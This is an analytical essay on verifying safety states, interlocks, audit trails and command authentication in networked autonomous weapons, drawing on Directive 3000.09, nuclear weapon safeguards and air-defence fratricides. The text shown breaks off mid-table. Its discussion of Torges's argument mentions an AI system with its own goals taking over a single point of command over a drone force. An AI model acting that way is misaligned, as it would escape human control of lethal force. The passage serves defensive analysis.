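# Verifying safety states and operator controls in networked autonomous weapons

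## What has to be verified, and what the rules require

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces increasingly run such weapons over shared networks, alongside remotely piloted ones, and the autonomy software (the program that steers a vehicle or chooses its actions) often comes from a different company than the vehicle. Keeping such a weapon under control requires that it be in the condition its operators think it is in and that it accept commands only from people entitled to give them. Verification means obtaining evidence that the controls for both requirements work, or worked, as claimed.

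An invented example shows how that evidence can mislead. An armed drone is circling over a valley, and its operator orders it to stand down. The operator's screen changes from "armed" to "safe" because the drone's communications program has acknowledged the order. But the autonomy software was restarting at that moment, did not receive the order and is still searching for targets. Every part of the drone would pass an inspection, yet the operator may send people into the valley because the screen shows "safe".

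A weapon's safety state, such as safe, standby, armed or autonomy off, determines whether it can move, select a target or fire. The displayed state is the safety state that the operator sees. It can be safe while the weapon is actually armed if the display relies on an acknowledgement, which is good evidence that a message arrived but much weaker evidence that every process able to fire has stopped. A display that read the firing circuit directly would be less likely to show the wrong state, although a sensor on that circuit can also fail.

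The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a similar failure in a hypothetical military logistics system, where the main interface confirms a stop while a delegated software agent keeps issuing changes. The article calls control "unverified" when there is no reliable evidence of whether an intervention worked, and distinguishes this from having evidence that it failed. It proposes narrowing the system's permissions until better evidence arrives. That is a sensible default for shipping supplies, but restricting a weapon that is defending troops under attack could leave those troops less protected, and much of the disagreement over the rules is about that risk.

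### Controls and records

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action until stated conditions hold. Many artillery fuzes cannot arm until they have undergone both the shock of firing and the spin of flight, so a shell that falls off a truck should not explode. A lockout holds a function disabled until an authorised person releases it. A technician who takes the key out of a naval gun's firing circuit before climbing into the mount is using a lockout. Testers verifying an interlock need to know how it responds to conditions, and for a lockout they also have to establish who can release it.

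Operator registration is a record of which people, consoles or terminals may command a system, with a means of enforcing it. For example, a brigade might list six control stations that may fly its drones. The registration works only if the drones reject commands from any other station.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of commands, states and users from which investigators can reconstruct an event. For an air-defence battery, it would include the radar tracks, the contents of each screen, the operators' inputs and the time of each launch. The record has integrity if no entry has changed since it was made, and completeness if it includes every relevant event. The log of the drone over the valley could have integrity and still be incomplete, with an unaltered entry reading "stand-down acknowledged" but no record of the program that kept running.

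Designers also have to choose a fail-safe state, which is the state a system enters when it loses contact, power or valid commands. A fail-safe state can still be dangerous. A drone that lands when its link drops may come down among civilians or be captured by the enemy, while one that keeps circling stays dangerous for as long as its battery lasts.

### Before fielding, during operation, after use

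Before a weapon enters service, tests, inspections and analysis of the design can show that a control works in a particular version under particular conditions. Suppose testers order a drone to stand down 300 times and it complies every time. If the trials are independent and resemble real use, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, because a drone with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 trials only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a fleet of 1,000 drones, a failure rate just under 1 per cent would still leave about ten active after a general order to stand down.

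The assumption that weapons fail independently is weak when they share software. A thousand drones that run the same program and meet the same unusual condition may all fail together, and a commander can learn little about that risk from an average failure rate.

While the weapon runs, the evidence consists of status messages, sensor readings and, in some designs, remote attestation, by which a device gives a distant checker evidence of the software it is running. Checks at this stage can expose a gap between displayed and actual state while there is still time to act. They depend on the link, however, and a drone that has gone silent may be jammed, destroyed or still hunting. They also have a deadline. The Eurasia Review article argues that a test of human control should cover the whole response, which can be put as a simple condition:

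t(detect) + t(decide) + t(deliver) + t(confirm) < t(harm)

If the sum on the left is larger, the operator can do everything correctly and still be too late. According to the article, an average response time should not hide occasional delays beyond the deadline.

After use, investigators can examine the audit trail and the wreckage and interview witnesses. They can establish what a weapon did on a particular day only at this stage, because no test can predict it with certainty. Their findings come too late for the people the weapon hit, but may protect others by revealing a condition that the testers never tried. The main weakness is that the weapon's owner usually also holds the records.

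### Hashes, signatures and authenticated commands

Several of these checks rely on the same few tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short code computed from data. The code changes if the data change, and it does not reveal the data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns any file, from a single word to a drone's entire software, into a code of 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as a given one. Very short records need extra care. If an entry can only read "safe" or "armed", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches, so designers add a secret random number to the entry before hashing it.

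A maintenance crew can compare the hash of the software on a drone with the hash of the version that passed its tests. A match is strong evidence that the two files are identical, but it does not show that the tested version was safe, or that the file the crew checked is the one the drone runs.

Hashes can also protect a log. If each entry eₙ goes into a hash together with the hash of the entry before it,

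hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁),

then altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest one can detect the alteration. The outside copy is essential, because a person who controls the entire log can simply recompute the chain. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann use hashes in this spirit in their proposal for sealed records of each attack. No arrangement of hashes can reveal an event that nobody recorded.

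A digital signature adds evidence of an order's origin. The commander's console keeps a private key secret, and the drone holds the matching public key. The console computes a signature from the order's hash with the private key, and the drone checks it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this order, but it doesn't identify who was at the console.

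Command authentication checks, before a weapon acts, that an order comes from a genuine sender and was not altered on the way. It can use a digital signature or a code made with a secret key that both ends share. Each order also needs a sequence number or timestamp so that an old order can't be reused. The weapon must then check the operator registration, because a console may be authorized to steer a drone but not to arm it. These checks would not have helped with the drone over the valley, because the order to stand down was genuine and the trouble began after the drone had accepted it.

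### Where failures come from

Most failures of control are probably accidents, such as a coding error, a broken sensor or an operator misreading a screen. With a standalone weapon, the damage tends to stay with that weapon or its production batch. A shared platform, meaning software or a network that several weapons, vendors or units use, lets one faulty update reach all of them at once. It also creates accidents that suppliers would not find by testing their own products separately. For example, a boat builder may use "standby" to mean that the engines are idling, while the supplier of the autonomy software uses it to mean a paused mission that can resume without a new order.

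Insiders are harder to stop with cryptography because their orders carry valid signatures. A careless insider leaves a console logged in or lends out a password, while a hostile one uses legitimate access for an unapproved purpose. Narrow permissions, two-person approval, and logs that the insider cannot edit all help. Sharing an account gives more people its permissions, and even an untampered log then cannot show which of them used it.

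A network gives an intruder more places to look for access, and a supplier with poor security can become a route to the vehicles of a more careful supplier. But one competent team can monitor a shared platform, and one repair protects every weapon connected to it, whereas a dozen separate systems might each wait months for a repair.

Unlike all of these, a state that wants to hide what its weapon did owns the weapon, the keys and the log. It can sign a false record with a genuine key, or switch the recording off. An investigation may be easier if an ally or a satellite company holds its own copy of the data, because the state then has to obtain that party's silence. But if the state runs the whole platform its units share, one administrator can alter every unit's records in the same place, which may make an investigation harder.

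US policy currently encourages more sharing of software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 at the Department of Defense (rebranded the Department of War by the Trump administration). The instruction directs the department's components to prefer existing software over new development and to share the code they write. It also treats AI-generated code as unverified, requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and requires teams to record which models and versions they used. Everyone who uses a shared component benefits from good review of it, but they also receive any error the review misses. Each weapon that uses the component still needs a test of how the component behaves in that weapon.

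### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, permits autonomous weapons provided that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Most of its requirements concern evidence that a weapon will behave as its commanders intend.

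The directive calls for "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software. Verification, in this narrower engineering sense, means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. The directive also calls for realistic testing during development and in operational conditions. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also show that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Testers must analyse unexpected emergent behaviour and test repeatedly against cyber attack, however the weapon was purchased.

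Retesting after software changes is the most technical part, and the most useful for safety states. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system, and a state transition matrix as a description of which states can lead to which others. For a simple invented drone the matrix might look like this:

| From | To safe | To standby | To armed |
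|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Yes | No |
| Standby | Yes | – | Only after an operator's release |
| Armed | Yes | Yes | – |

The "No" in the top row is an interlock, and the condition below it is a lockout. Suppose an update adds a state called "resume", from which the drone can return to the armed state by itself after a lost link. The table gains a row and a column, and the drone can now bypass the lockout, though nobody designed the new state for that purpose. The directive requires tests of later software to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded and to identify any new operating states. The director of the Pentagon's operational test office can then order extra testing of each new or revised state. A change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system.

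This is a good way to catch the "resume" problem, but it would catch the case of the drone over the valley only if the testers described that drone in enough detail. A matrix with one state per drone cannot represent a drone whose communications program is safe while its autonomy software is armed. Treating the state as a vector, with one entry per program, solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With three possible states per program, two programs give 9 combinations and ten give 59,049. That is too many to test by hand, and the directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

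The directive requires system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity to be appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised parties. It refers to other documents for the details, including Military Standard 882E on system safety.

The directive requires the operator's interface to be understandable, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. The feedback requirement is the closest the directive comes to addressing differences between displayed and actual states. On a generous reading, it rules out incorrect feedback. But the directive doesn't limit how old a displayed state may be, require the display to draw on the firing circuit or the autonomy software, or specify what the screen should show when the true state is unknown. A developer could argue that the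 drone over the valley met these requirements because it had both a status display and a procedure for standing down.

Senior officials check these points for weapons that need special approval. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before fielding. At the later stage they have to verify, among other things, the status feedback, the deactivation procedures and a regime for monitoring the weapon in service. Several classes of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the separate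 section on testing, so the rules still require tests for an urgent weapon.

### What the directive leaves open

The Department of Defense directive lists human error, coding errors, jamming, cyber attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. This open-ended list covers accidents and intruders well, but it does not name the hostile insider and is not meant to address a government concealing its own conduct. The glossary does not define interlock, lockout or audit trail. The directive requires technologies and data sources to be "auditable" by relevant personnel, but does not specify which events a weapon must record, how long the record must be kept or who may not alter it. It also does not quantify "sufficient confidence", though it assigns one under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

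The directive's scope is also a problem for networked weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, and it may or may not cover software that only passes data and recommendations between weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This argument is persuasive for the verification of safety states, because a fault in that software can change the behaviour of every weapon connected to it, and separate reviews of each drone could miss it.

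The department does all the checking itself. The military services test their own weapons, the operational test office evaluates those under its oversight, and the officials who approve a weapon draw on a working group of government employees. The rules give no role to an outside body and don't require the department to publish results. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews under the new version, a spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) had received the same answer at a briefing in January 2023, and cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 version. It is reasonable to keep a weapon's weak points secret, but it is harder to see what an enemy would gain from knowing how many reviews took place.

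The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, a mix of weapons and other tools. For three of the ten, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The auditors were comparing the projects with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not with Directive 3000.09, and some projects were at an early stage. But the directive also requires monitoring in service, which is the only one of the three kinds of check that can catch a false display in time.

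### The revision of 2026 and the operational test office

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required a review every year afterwards. No updated text had come to light by early December, but the Pentagon may have met the deadline without publishing the update. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure. The 2023 text is therefore still the latest version that outsiders can examine.

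Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 policy as a Pentagon official, told the news site NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also quotes Senator Ruben Gallego, who feared that the department would change policy without thinking through the consequences. Horowitz's argument is reasonable for accidents, because commanders want drones that follow orders. But the military has much less incentive to keep records whose main use would be to show that a unit misused a working weapon.

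Congress may settle some of this by statute. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the review process into law and require methods of intervention, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, monitoring data for controllers and records of target selection (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. That would fill the largest gaps in the 2023 text on audit trails. The House version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage.

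Meanwhile the department has been shortening its reviews. A memorandum of 28 September, which covers only counter-drone systems, bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is a fair demand when troops are under drone attack, and a second review of an identical product adds little. The department's announcement, as it appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits the rule against repeat reviews to the same system, configuration and use case. But on a shared network, an update to a different product can change a weapon's configuration, and the weapon's owner may not know.

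Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reported that realistic exercises and, when possible, combat are to test which systems should be expanded. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 directive, which defines fielding as placing a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". By that definition, a weapon being tested in combat has already been fielded, so the checks that come before fielding should already be complete. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

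All of this increases reliance on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons separately from the people who buy them. The directive makes the office responsible for standards for realistic testing and for collecting data after fielding, and for deciding which software changes need new tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its staff by roughly half. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 then proposed to reduce its funding by two-thirds, as Liang notes. The office's duties under the directive did not change. Retesting is most likely to suffer, because it depends on the office noticing a change and ordering a test, and shared software changes often. Outsiders can hardly measure the effect because the department does not discuss individual reviews.

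The Senate bill that relies on this office would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know its weapons better than a small central office could, and would probably test them sooner. But its purpose would be to get those weapons adopted quickly, which could bias its testing.

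## Nuclear weapon locks

Governments have worked harder to make certain of the safety state of nuclear weapons than of any other weapon. A warhead must not detonate in a crash or a fire, but it must work when the president orders its use, even if that order comes after thirty years. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces three disciplines that developed around this problem in the United States. Safety deals with accidents, security with theft and sabotage, and use control with people who have a weapon but no authority to fire it.

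The safe state of early nuclear weapons was easy to see because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate container and inserted it shortly before use. The "sealed-pit" weapons of the late 1950s held the nuclear material and the high explosive together permanently. They were quicker to use and easier to maintain, but their safety depended on switches inside the casing. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that four separate control mechanisms made an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

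### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, both set to "safe". The forces of the breakup pulled out safing pins that normally come out only when a crew releases a weapon, and both bombs began their arming sequences.

The first bomb came down by parachute almost undamaged, and its arm/safe switch, still at "safe", prevented a detonation. The second fell free, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned the indicator on its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts behind it, so the switch could no longer carry the current needed for a detonation.

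Within weeks, a report by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of the complete weapon, found that the first bomb's switch had worked as intended. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, was more critical in a 1969 memo. According to Arms Control Wonk's (2013) account of the memo, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). Both judgments can be right, because one success is little evidence of how often the switch would fail. The National Security Archive notes that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

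The accident also shows that four controls can give much less protection than expected when a single event, in this case the aircraft's breakup, acts on several of them at once. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) draws the lesson from Goldsboro that a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one released by its crew. An interlock that senses a fall therefore cannot confirm that anyone wanted to drop the bomb.

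### The Walske criteria and the arithmetic of testing

In 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and burned with five nuclear weapons on board. The weapons were exposed to cold and then fire, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968 scattered radioactive material. None of these accidents caused a nuclear detonation.

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation in new weapons. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces them. The probability must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or one in a million in an accident. Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its "prearm" signal, which it needs before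 it can arm and fire.

Nobody can demonstrate such numbers by testing whole weapons. The reasoning behind the 300 stand-down trials described earlier works for any failure rate p. For 95 per cent confidence, a design that fails at that rate must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all n trials. So (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

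| Claim | Failure rate below | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Drone obeys a stand-down order | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| One nuclear safety switch holds | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Weapon survives an accident without detonating | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Weapon gets through its normal lifetime without detonating | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Staging three million accidents would use up about a hundred times as many weapons as the United States owned in the late 1960s. The record of real accidents is too small to replace such tests. The US government counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which produced a nuclear detonation. If each counts as an independent trial, the record shows only that the risk per accident was below about 9 per cent. Even that limit is too low, because some of the weapons had no nuclear material installed.

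The 3/p rule also assumes that the tests resemble the accidents that will happen. Nobody can list all of those accidents, and running more trials would not solve this problem. Donnell concludes that it is "impossible to test-in safety", so designers have to build it in. Rowan adds in *A Perfect Record* that risk assessments of this kind may neglect human error.

Sandia's engineers reduced the burden by dividing it. Wolfgang explains that two safety devices in series, each with a failure rate of one in a thousand, can together meet the one-in-a-million limit. Testing each takes about 3,000 trials, so the total falls from 3 million to 6,000. The saving depends on an assumption about how the devices fail:

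P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the second factor is also one in a thousand, the result is one in a million. But if whatever defeats device A also defeats device B one time in ten, the result is one in ten thousand, a hundred times the limit, even though each device passed its own tests. The evidence that the devices are independent therefore has to come mainly from knowledge of how they work. This knowledge is much easier to obtain if the devices are few, simple and based on different physical effects.

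### Strong links, weak links and the unique signal

The resulting design surrounds the parts needed for detonation with a barrier called an exclusion region. It keeps out any electrical or mechanical energy that could set them off. The barrier has gates so that the weapon can still be fired when intended. Each gate is a strong link, a switch that stays locked through crashes, shocks and a fair amount of heat. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the arrangement to a vault in which each door opens only to its own signal.

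Any lock fails if a fire is hot enough, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part it cannot detonate without. Designers make the weak link from materials that will fail permanently before the strong links do. Wolfgang compares the two kinds of link to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in a fire. The ice cream melts long before the lock, and the weapon is likewise disabled before its strong links fail. The order of failure follows from properties such as melting temperature, which engineers can measure on samples, so they do not need to predict how the fire starts.

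The unique signal deals with the problem of intent that Goldsboro exposed. It is a fixed sequence of events of two types. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Mueller, Spray and Cooper, 1992) compares it to a route through a maze. At each junction the strong link accepts only one of two directions, and a single wrong turn locks it. With 24 junctions, random choices would produce the right route about once in 17 million attempts (2²⁴). Accidents are not random, though, because a damaged cable may repeat the same pulse, so designers choose sequences that such faults are even less likely to produce than chance.

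The sequence is usually not secret, because its purpose is to prevent accidents rather than keep out a thief. Some strong links receive it from a person's deliberate action at a console, and others from equipment that senses a real launch or flight.

The most useful idea for networked weapons in Mueller and colleagues' report is that equipment between the console and the strong link may pass on only one event at a time and must not store the sequence. A computer on the route can translate an event into another format, but it never holds enough information to open the lock by mistake. Engineers therefore need only the console and the strong link to respond predictably to accidents. They do not have to analyse every cable and processor in between, or repeat the analysis whenever somebody modifies one, which Mueller and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive.

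Complex software is hard to fit into the rest of this approach because its failures are harder to predict than those of steel, which softens over a known range of temperatures. A program can work for years and then fail on one unusual input. A backup computer that runs the same program does not count as a second strong link, because both can fail together. Even programs written by different teams can share a mistake in the specification. Mathematical proof can help with small programs, but autonomy software is large, and an update can invalidate both the proof and the trials.

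These principles did not fix the weapons already in service. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the first weapon with the full design, the B61-5 bomb, appeared in 1977, nine years after Walske's letter. In the meantime, Sandia's experts reviewed the older weapons and found that for some accidents they could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was. They named four types that needed urgent attention. The National Security Archive recounts that the Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four types remained a concern.

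### Permissive action links

None of these devices would stop a person who has a weapon and knows how to operate it. The permissive action link, or PAL, is meant to do that by preventing arming until someone enters the right code, which makes it a lockout in the terms used here. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, calls it a cryptographic combination lock. He lists enemies, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies among those it guards against, and says concern about allies was the original motivation.

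The people who guard a nuclear weapon do not hold its code. A higher headquarters releases the code when it authorises use. The Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that two different codes must be entered at nearly the same time, so that no individual can arm a weapon alone. The codes usually change on a regular schedule. This requires a good deal of equipment away from the weapon. Sandia Lab News describes systems at headquarters and bases that recode, lock and unlock PALs and protect the messages that carry the orders.

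A permissive action link (PAL) enforces a kind of operator registration, but a correct code, like a digital signature, does not identify the person who used it. A correct code also does not show that the order was wise or lawful.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

Even when the locks hold, operators may be unable to confirm it. On 23 October 2010, a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with its 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes. Five underground launch control centres normally take turns polling the missiles for their status. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that one centre transmitted in the wrong time slot, and the crews received what an Air Force spokesman called "unverifiable info". Monitoring returned once the crews had isolated and shut down that centre (*Closer to the Root Cause*,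 Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The investigators traced the fault to one replacement circuit card that was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated. *Missteps plague U.S. nuclear missile force* (Burns, 2013) cites their report as showing that the same thing had happened in 1998. Investigators at the time recommended laying a straightedge across the cards after any replacement, but the Air Force never adopted the check. According to the 2010 report, the check might have prevented the incident completely.

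Accounts differ on how serious the outage was. emptywheel's *We've never lost complete command and control and functionality of 50 ICBMs* (2010) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the intruder and warhead-separation alarms were offline. The Air Force denied a power failure and said that backup systems could still control the missiles. An airborne command post could have launched them on the president's order. These claims are compatible because crews may be able to launch a missile without knowing its condition. The crews' response suggests that they took the loss of monitoring seriously. Security forces hurried to the silos to check for break-ins, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010), and inspecting all 50 took several hours.

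The missiles were almost certainly safe throughout, since their physical locks did not depend on the network. The operators also saw error messages, which were much better than a false "safe". The fault affected only one squadron, and the base's other two, with 50 missiles each, remained fully operational. But one badly seated card left crews unable to verify the state of 50 weapons from their consoles, so they sent people to check in person. This works for a missile that stays in its silo, but a drone that has lost contact over enemy territory may be far away by the time anyone arrives.

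### Torges's case for borrowing nuclear safeguards

In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that armed forces should adapt nuclear safeguards before they hand too much of their command structure to machines. He points out that human soldiers generally obey but can question an order that makes no sense, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is clearly unlawful, so a bad order from the top does not automatically reach every weapon.

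Autonomous weapons remove some of this resistance. One pilot can direct several drones in place of aircraft that other pilots would once have flown, and a lead drone can then direct the rest. If this continued to its limit, one person would command a force that never hesitates. A hacker, a person planning a coup or an AI system with goals of its own would then have to take over only that one point of control. Torges presents this as the extreme case, but argues that the danger grows earlier, as fewer people control a decisive share of the force.

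Torges finds three types of safeguard in nuclear command. Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one compromised person or system can reach. Soundness of command checks the order itself, by requiring a second person's agreement or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. He expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it.

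His premise about soldiers is somewhat optimistic, since troops have often carried out unlawful orders and taken part in coups. Still, persuading a thousand people is plausibly harder than stealing one administrator's password. Only some of the nuclear remedies suit weapons that are cheap, numerous and frequently updated.

#### Integrity of command

The authentication used in nuclear weapon locks transfers well to drones. A drone can check a digital signature with inexpensive electronics, and because it holds only the public key, an enemy who captures it cannot use that key to forge orders. Keeping track of which keys are authorised is harder. Nuclear weapons are kept under guard while specialists manage their codes, but a drone unit may lose aircraft every day and change operators every week. If its list of authorised consoles is out of date, the drones may accept a captured console or reject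 a legitimate one.

A PAL-style lockout also makes a drone useless if jamming blocks the unlock code. A commander may therefore want to unlock the weapon before take-off, for a limited area and time. This is a reasonable compromise, but the code no longer prevents the drone from attacking within those limits.

Physical interlocks are probably the most valuable safeguard to adopt from nuclear weapons, although Torges's summary of integrity stresses cryptography and hardened command systems. Donnell suggests similar measures for conventional weapons, such as a missile that destroys itself when it veers off course. In the earlier example, a separate switch on the drone over the valley could have cut the firing circuit when the stand-down order arrived, even while the autonomy software was restarting. The order would have to reach the switch without passing through that software, and a sensor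 on the switch could then feed the operator's display. For a drone that attacks by crashing into its target, the switch could disable the warhead but not prevent the crash.

The rule against storing the unique signal on the way to the lock also suits software that is updated often. If the autonomy software never holds the code that closes the firing circuit, a faulty update cannot supply it by mistake. But a drone meant to rearm itself after losing contact has to carry permission to do so on board, which removes much of this protection.

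Cheap weapons have an advantage in testing. If each trial destroys a $1,000 drone, 3,000 trials cost $3 million, which is affordable for a large fleet. Testers could then claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. That could still mean nearly 100 failures among 100,000 drones, though each would do far less damage than a nuclear detonation. But if the software changes every two weeks and each version needs 3,000 trials, testers would have to run 78,000 trials a year. They can avoid most of this repetition for a firing switch that the updates cannot affect, but not for target-recognition software.

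The nuclear comparison is weakest for that software. The Walske limits stop applying once the weapon receives its prearm signal, because from then on somebody intends it to explode. Unlike a nuclear warhead, an autonomous weapon still chooses whom to attack after it is armed. It may therefore be most dangerous after a genuine order has properly armed it, and a strong link cannot prevent it from mistaking a school bus for a tank.

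#### Containment

Dividing a fleet into groups with separate keys takes fairly little work. If 1,000 drones were divided into twenty equal groups, someone who stole one group's command key could control only 50 of them. But a flaw in software that all the groups use could still affect all 1,000. Avoiding that would require different programs, each with its own developers and tests. Using different programs would conflict with the Pentagon's current preference for shared code. It might also make each program worse, because the same number of reviewers would have more code to examine.

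Torges may therefore overestimate how readily commanders will adopt containment. They want to limit the damage from an intrusion, but they also want one interface, one source of updates and drones that any unit can use. In the F.E. Warren case, the Air Force failed to adopt even a nearly free check that clearly served its interests. A modest version of containment seems more realistic, with units keeping separate keys and receiving updates at different times so that a fault can appear in a small group first.

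#### Soundness of command

The two-person rule works for nuclear weapons partly because they are so rarely used. A ship under attack by drones cannot wait for two officers to approve every shot, but the rule could still apply to activating a large group, changing its permitted area or updating its software. If the rule covered only large orders, it would need to add up smaller ones, or one person could avoid it by sending ten orders for 50 drones instead of one for 500.

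Building machines that refuse unlawful orders is much harder. The software would have to determine whether an order is lawful from the same incomplete sensor data that might cause it to misidentify the target, and an enemy could try to trigger refusals by staging what looks like a protected site. Fixed limits on area, time and number of weapons are cruder, but testers can check them.

The history of the PAL supports Torges's view of the incentives. According to Bellovin, it was originally meant to restrain allies, and it also restrains troops who might act on their own. In both cases it strengthens the authority of whoever controls the codes, but it does not restrain a president who gives a bad order.

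## Air defences that fired on friendly aircraft: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Engineers can make a nuclear weapon's lock slow and strict because the weapon will probably never leave storage. An air-defence crew may have only a minute to stop an incoming missile, so software does much of the target detection and identification, and sometimes launches the interceptor. Friendly aircraft cross the same airspace all day, and their crews bear much of the risk when the software or its operators make a mistake.

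During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group, though both crew members survived. In each case, someone on the friendly side seems to have been wrong about the condition of a piece of equipment. As far as the published findings show, nobody had hacked the weapons, and their operators were authorised to use them.

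### How a Patriot battery works

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for its operators. The radar tracks each object it detects, and software uses the object's flight profile and other characteristics to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's transmissions, so it could be aimed at the battery itself. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

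The battery uses identification friend or foe (IFF) to recognise friendly aircraft. The battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. The coalition in Iraq used several versions, including the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the battery may not have the right codes.

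What happens next depends on two settings. As Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains, the battery can run in semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, or in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The launchers can also be on standby or ready. For a track that the software has classified as a target, the combinations work like this:

| Launchers | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
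|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch |
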